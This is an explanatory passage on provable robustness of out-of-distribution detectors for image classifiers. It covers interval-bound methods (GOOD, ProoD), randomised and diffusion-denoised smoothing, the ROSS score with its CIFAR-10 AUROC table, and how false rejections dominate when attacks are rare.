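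The limits are always valid but often too wide. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the calculation treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The extra width accumulates from layer to layer, so the method works best on shallow networks.

At the last layer, the calculation gives the most by which any logit can exceed any other. If that lead is at most u and there are ten classes, no class can have a probability above

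$$\frac{1}{1+9e^{-u}}$$

If a CIFAR-10 classifier's largest logit exceeds each of the others by at most 0.97, its confidence stays below 22.7%. GOOD guaranteed this confidence bound for a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, under any attack within a budget of 0.01.

The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is about a third of the usual 8/255. Enforcing the limit on every training outlier also lowered the network's confidence on many CIFAR-10 images, partly because the outlier collection still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. One version therefore enforced the limit only on the 80% of outliers where it was easiest to meet.

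*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* describes GOOD's loss of accuracy as small. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), a later paper by the same researchers, describes GOOD's accuracy of about 91% on CIFAR-10 as far from the state of the art. It attributes this to the shallow networks that the intervals require.

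Their own method, ProoD, moves the proof to a separate network. This discriminator estimates the probability d(x) that an image is in-distribution, and the system mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal ones:

$$p(y\mid x)=d(x)\,p_{\text{classifier}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1-d(x)}{K}$$

Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain of a class, the system's confidence can't exceed d(x) + (1 − d(x))/K, where d(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the input is in-distribution and K is the number of classes. If interval bounds prove that d stays below 0.2 for every perturbation the attacker is allowed, the limit with ten classes is 0.2 + 0.08 = 28%. The proof only has to cover the small discriminator, so the classifier can have any design and keeps nearly all of its accuracy. A constraint on the discriminator's last layer also prevents high confidence far from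 the data, a problem that Hein and colleagues had proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

ProoD's operator still has to balance proven performance against ordinary performance. Adding a constant to the discriminator's logit makes it more likely to accept images. Adding 3, for example, raises a d of 0.01 to about 0.17 and the confidence limit from 11% to 25%. Meinke and colleagues found that a low d strengthens the guarantees but can worsen detection of unaltered outliers.

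Neither certificate protects images of known classes. An attacker can still make the classifier mislabel a frog or make the system reject it. Meinke and colleagues left these attacks out because robustness on known classes usually lowers clean accuracy. ProoD works with any classifier, so an operator could use an adversarially trained one to make mislabelling harder, though without a proof. The proofs don't cover larger budgets or other kinds of change, and they give no useful guarantee for an outlier whose calculated limit is high.

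### Smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a detector without examining its layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the detector's scores. The noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so their averages can't differ much. If the score lies between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning familiar, and the average for an outlier is s, an attacker with an l2 budget of r can raise it to at most

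$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.12 and s = 0.2, a budget of 0.1 allows a score of up to 0.50. A budget of 0.5 allows more than 0.999, so the certificate is useless there. The l2 budget of 0.1 covers l-infinity changes of less than half a brightness step.

Adding more noise increases the certified distance but hides the content of the image. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) describes this as a major limitation, since noise can cover the defect the detector has to find. The certified distance also depends on the threshold, so the paper calculates a certified AUROC over many thresholds.

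A diffusion model can reduce the damage by removing the noise from each copy before the detector scores it. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses this to give l2 certificates to existing detectors without retraining them, using noise with σ = 0.12. It also combines the method with a certified discriminator for l-infinity changes of up to 0.01. Every input requires many noisy copies and a run of the diffusion model, and the guarantee holds only with high probability because the average is estimated from a sample.

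ROSS, which Stoica and colleagues proposed in May 2026, uses smoothing but doesn't provide a certificate. It scores 25 noisy copies of each input, takes the median, and raises the score if the median is high and the copies agree closely. The table gives its AUROC on CIFAR-10 with GEN as the underlying score and an attacker who alters the out-of-distribution images.

| Noise σ | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
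|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With the recommended noise of 0.1, the AUROC at 8/255 was between 0.51 and 0.59 for all four underlying scores and both directions of attack. This is far better than the 0.04 for GEN alone but only slightly better than guessing. The 25 copies run in parallel, so on a graphics card ROSS took about 1.2 times as long as computing a plain softmax score.

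These attacks targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS itself. When Stoica and colleagues attacked the complete score in a smaller test with five copies, the AUROC was about 3 points higher than under the simpler attack. They argue that random noise makes the gradients less precise. But an informed attacker can always use the simpler attack, so a weaker adaptive attack is a sign that its search missed stronger attacks. The published figures are upper bounds on ROSS's robustness.

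### How many refusals are attacks

A detector that passes all these tests can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and refuses 5% of legitimate inputs. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks, of which it refuses 90, and 99,900 legitimate inputs, of which it refuses 4,995. Attacks therefore make up

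$$\frac{90}{90+4995}\approx 1.8\%$$

of the refusals. A person who reviews them would look at about 55 legitimate inputs for every attack. Lowering the false rejection rate helps much more than catching the remaining attacks.

| False rejection rate | Refusals per 100,000 inputs | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,085 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 190 | 47% |

The table assumes that the detector still catches 90% of attacks at each rate, which is optimistic. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the signature-guided verifier caught only 21.5% of joint l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, so attacks would make up about 2% of the inputs it rejects.

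The attacks that get through also matter more if the attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of passing, at least one of seven attempts is more likely than not to pass. Limiting repeated attempts may therefore help the operator more than raising the detection rate by a few percentage points.
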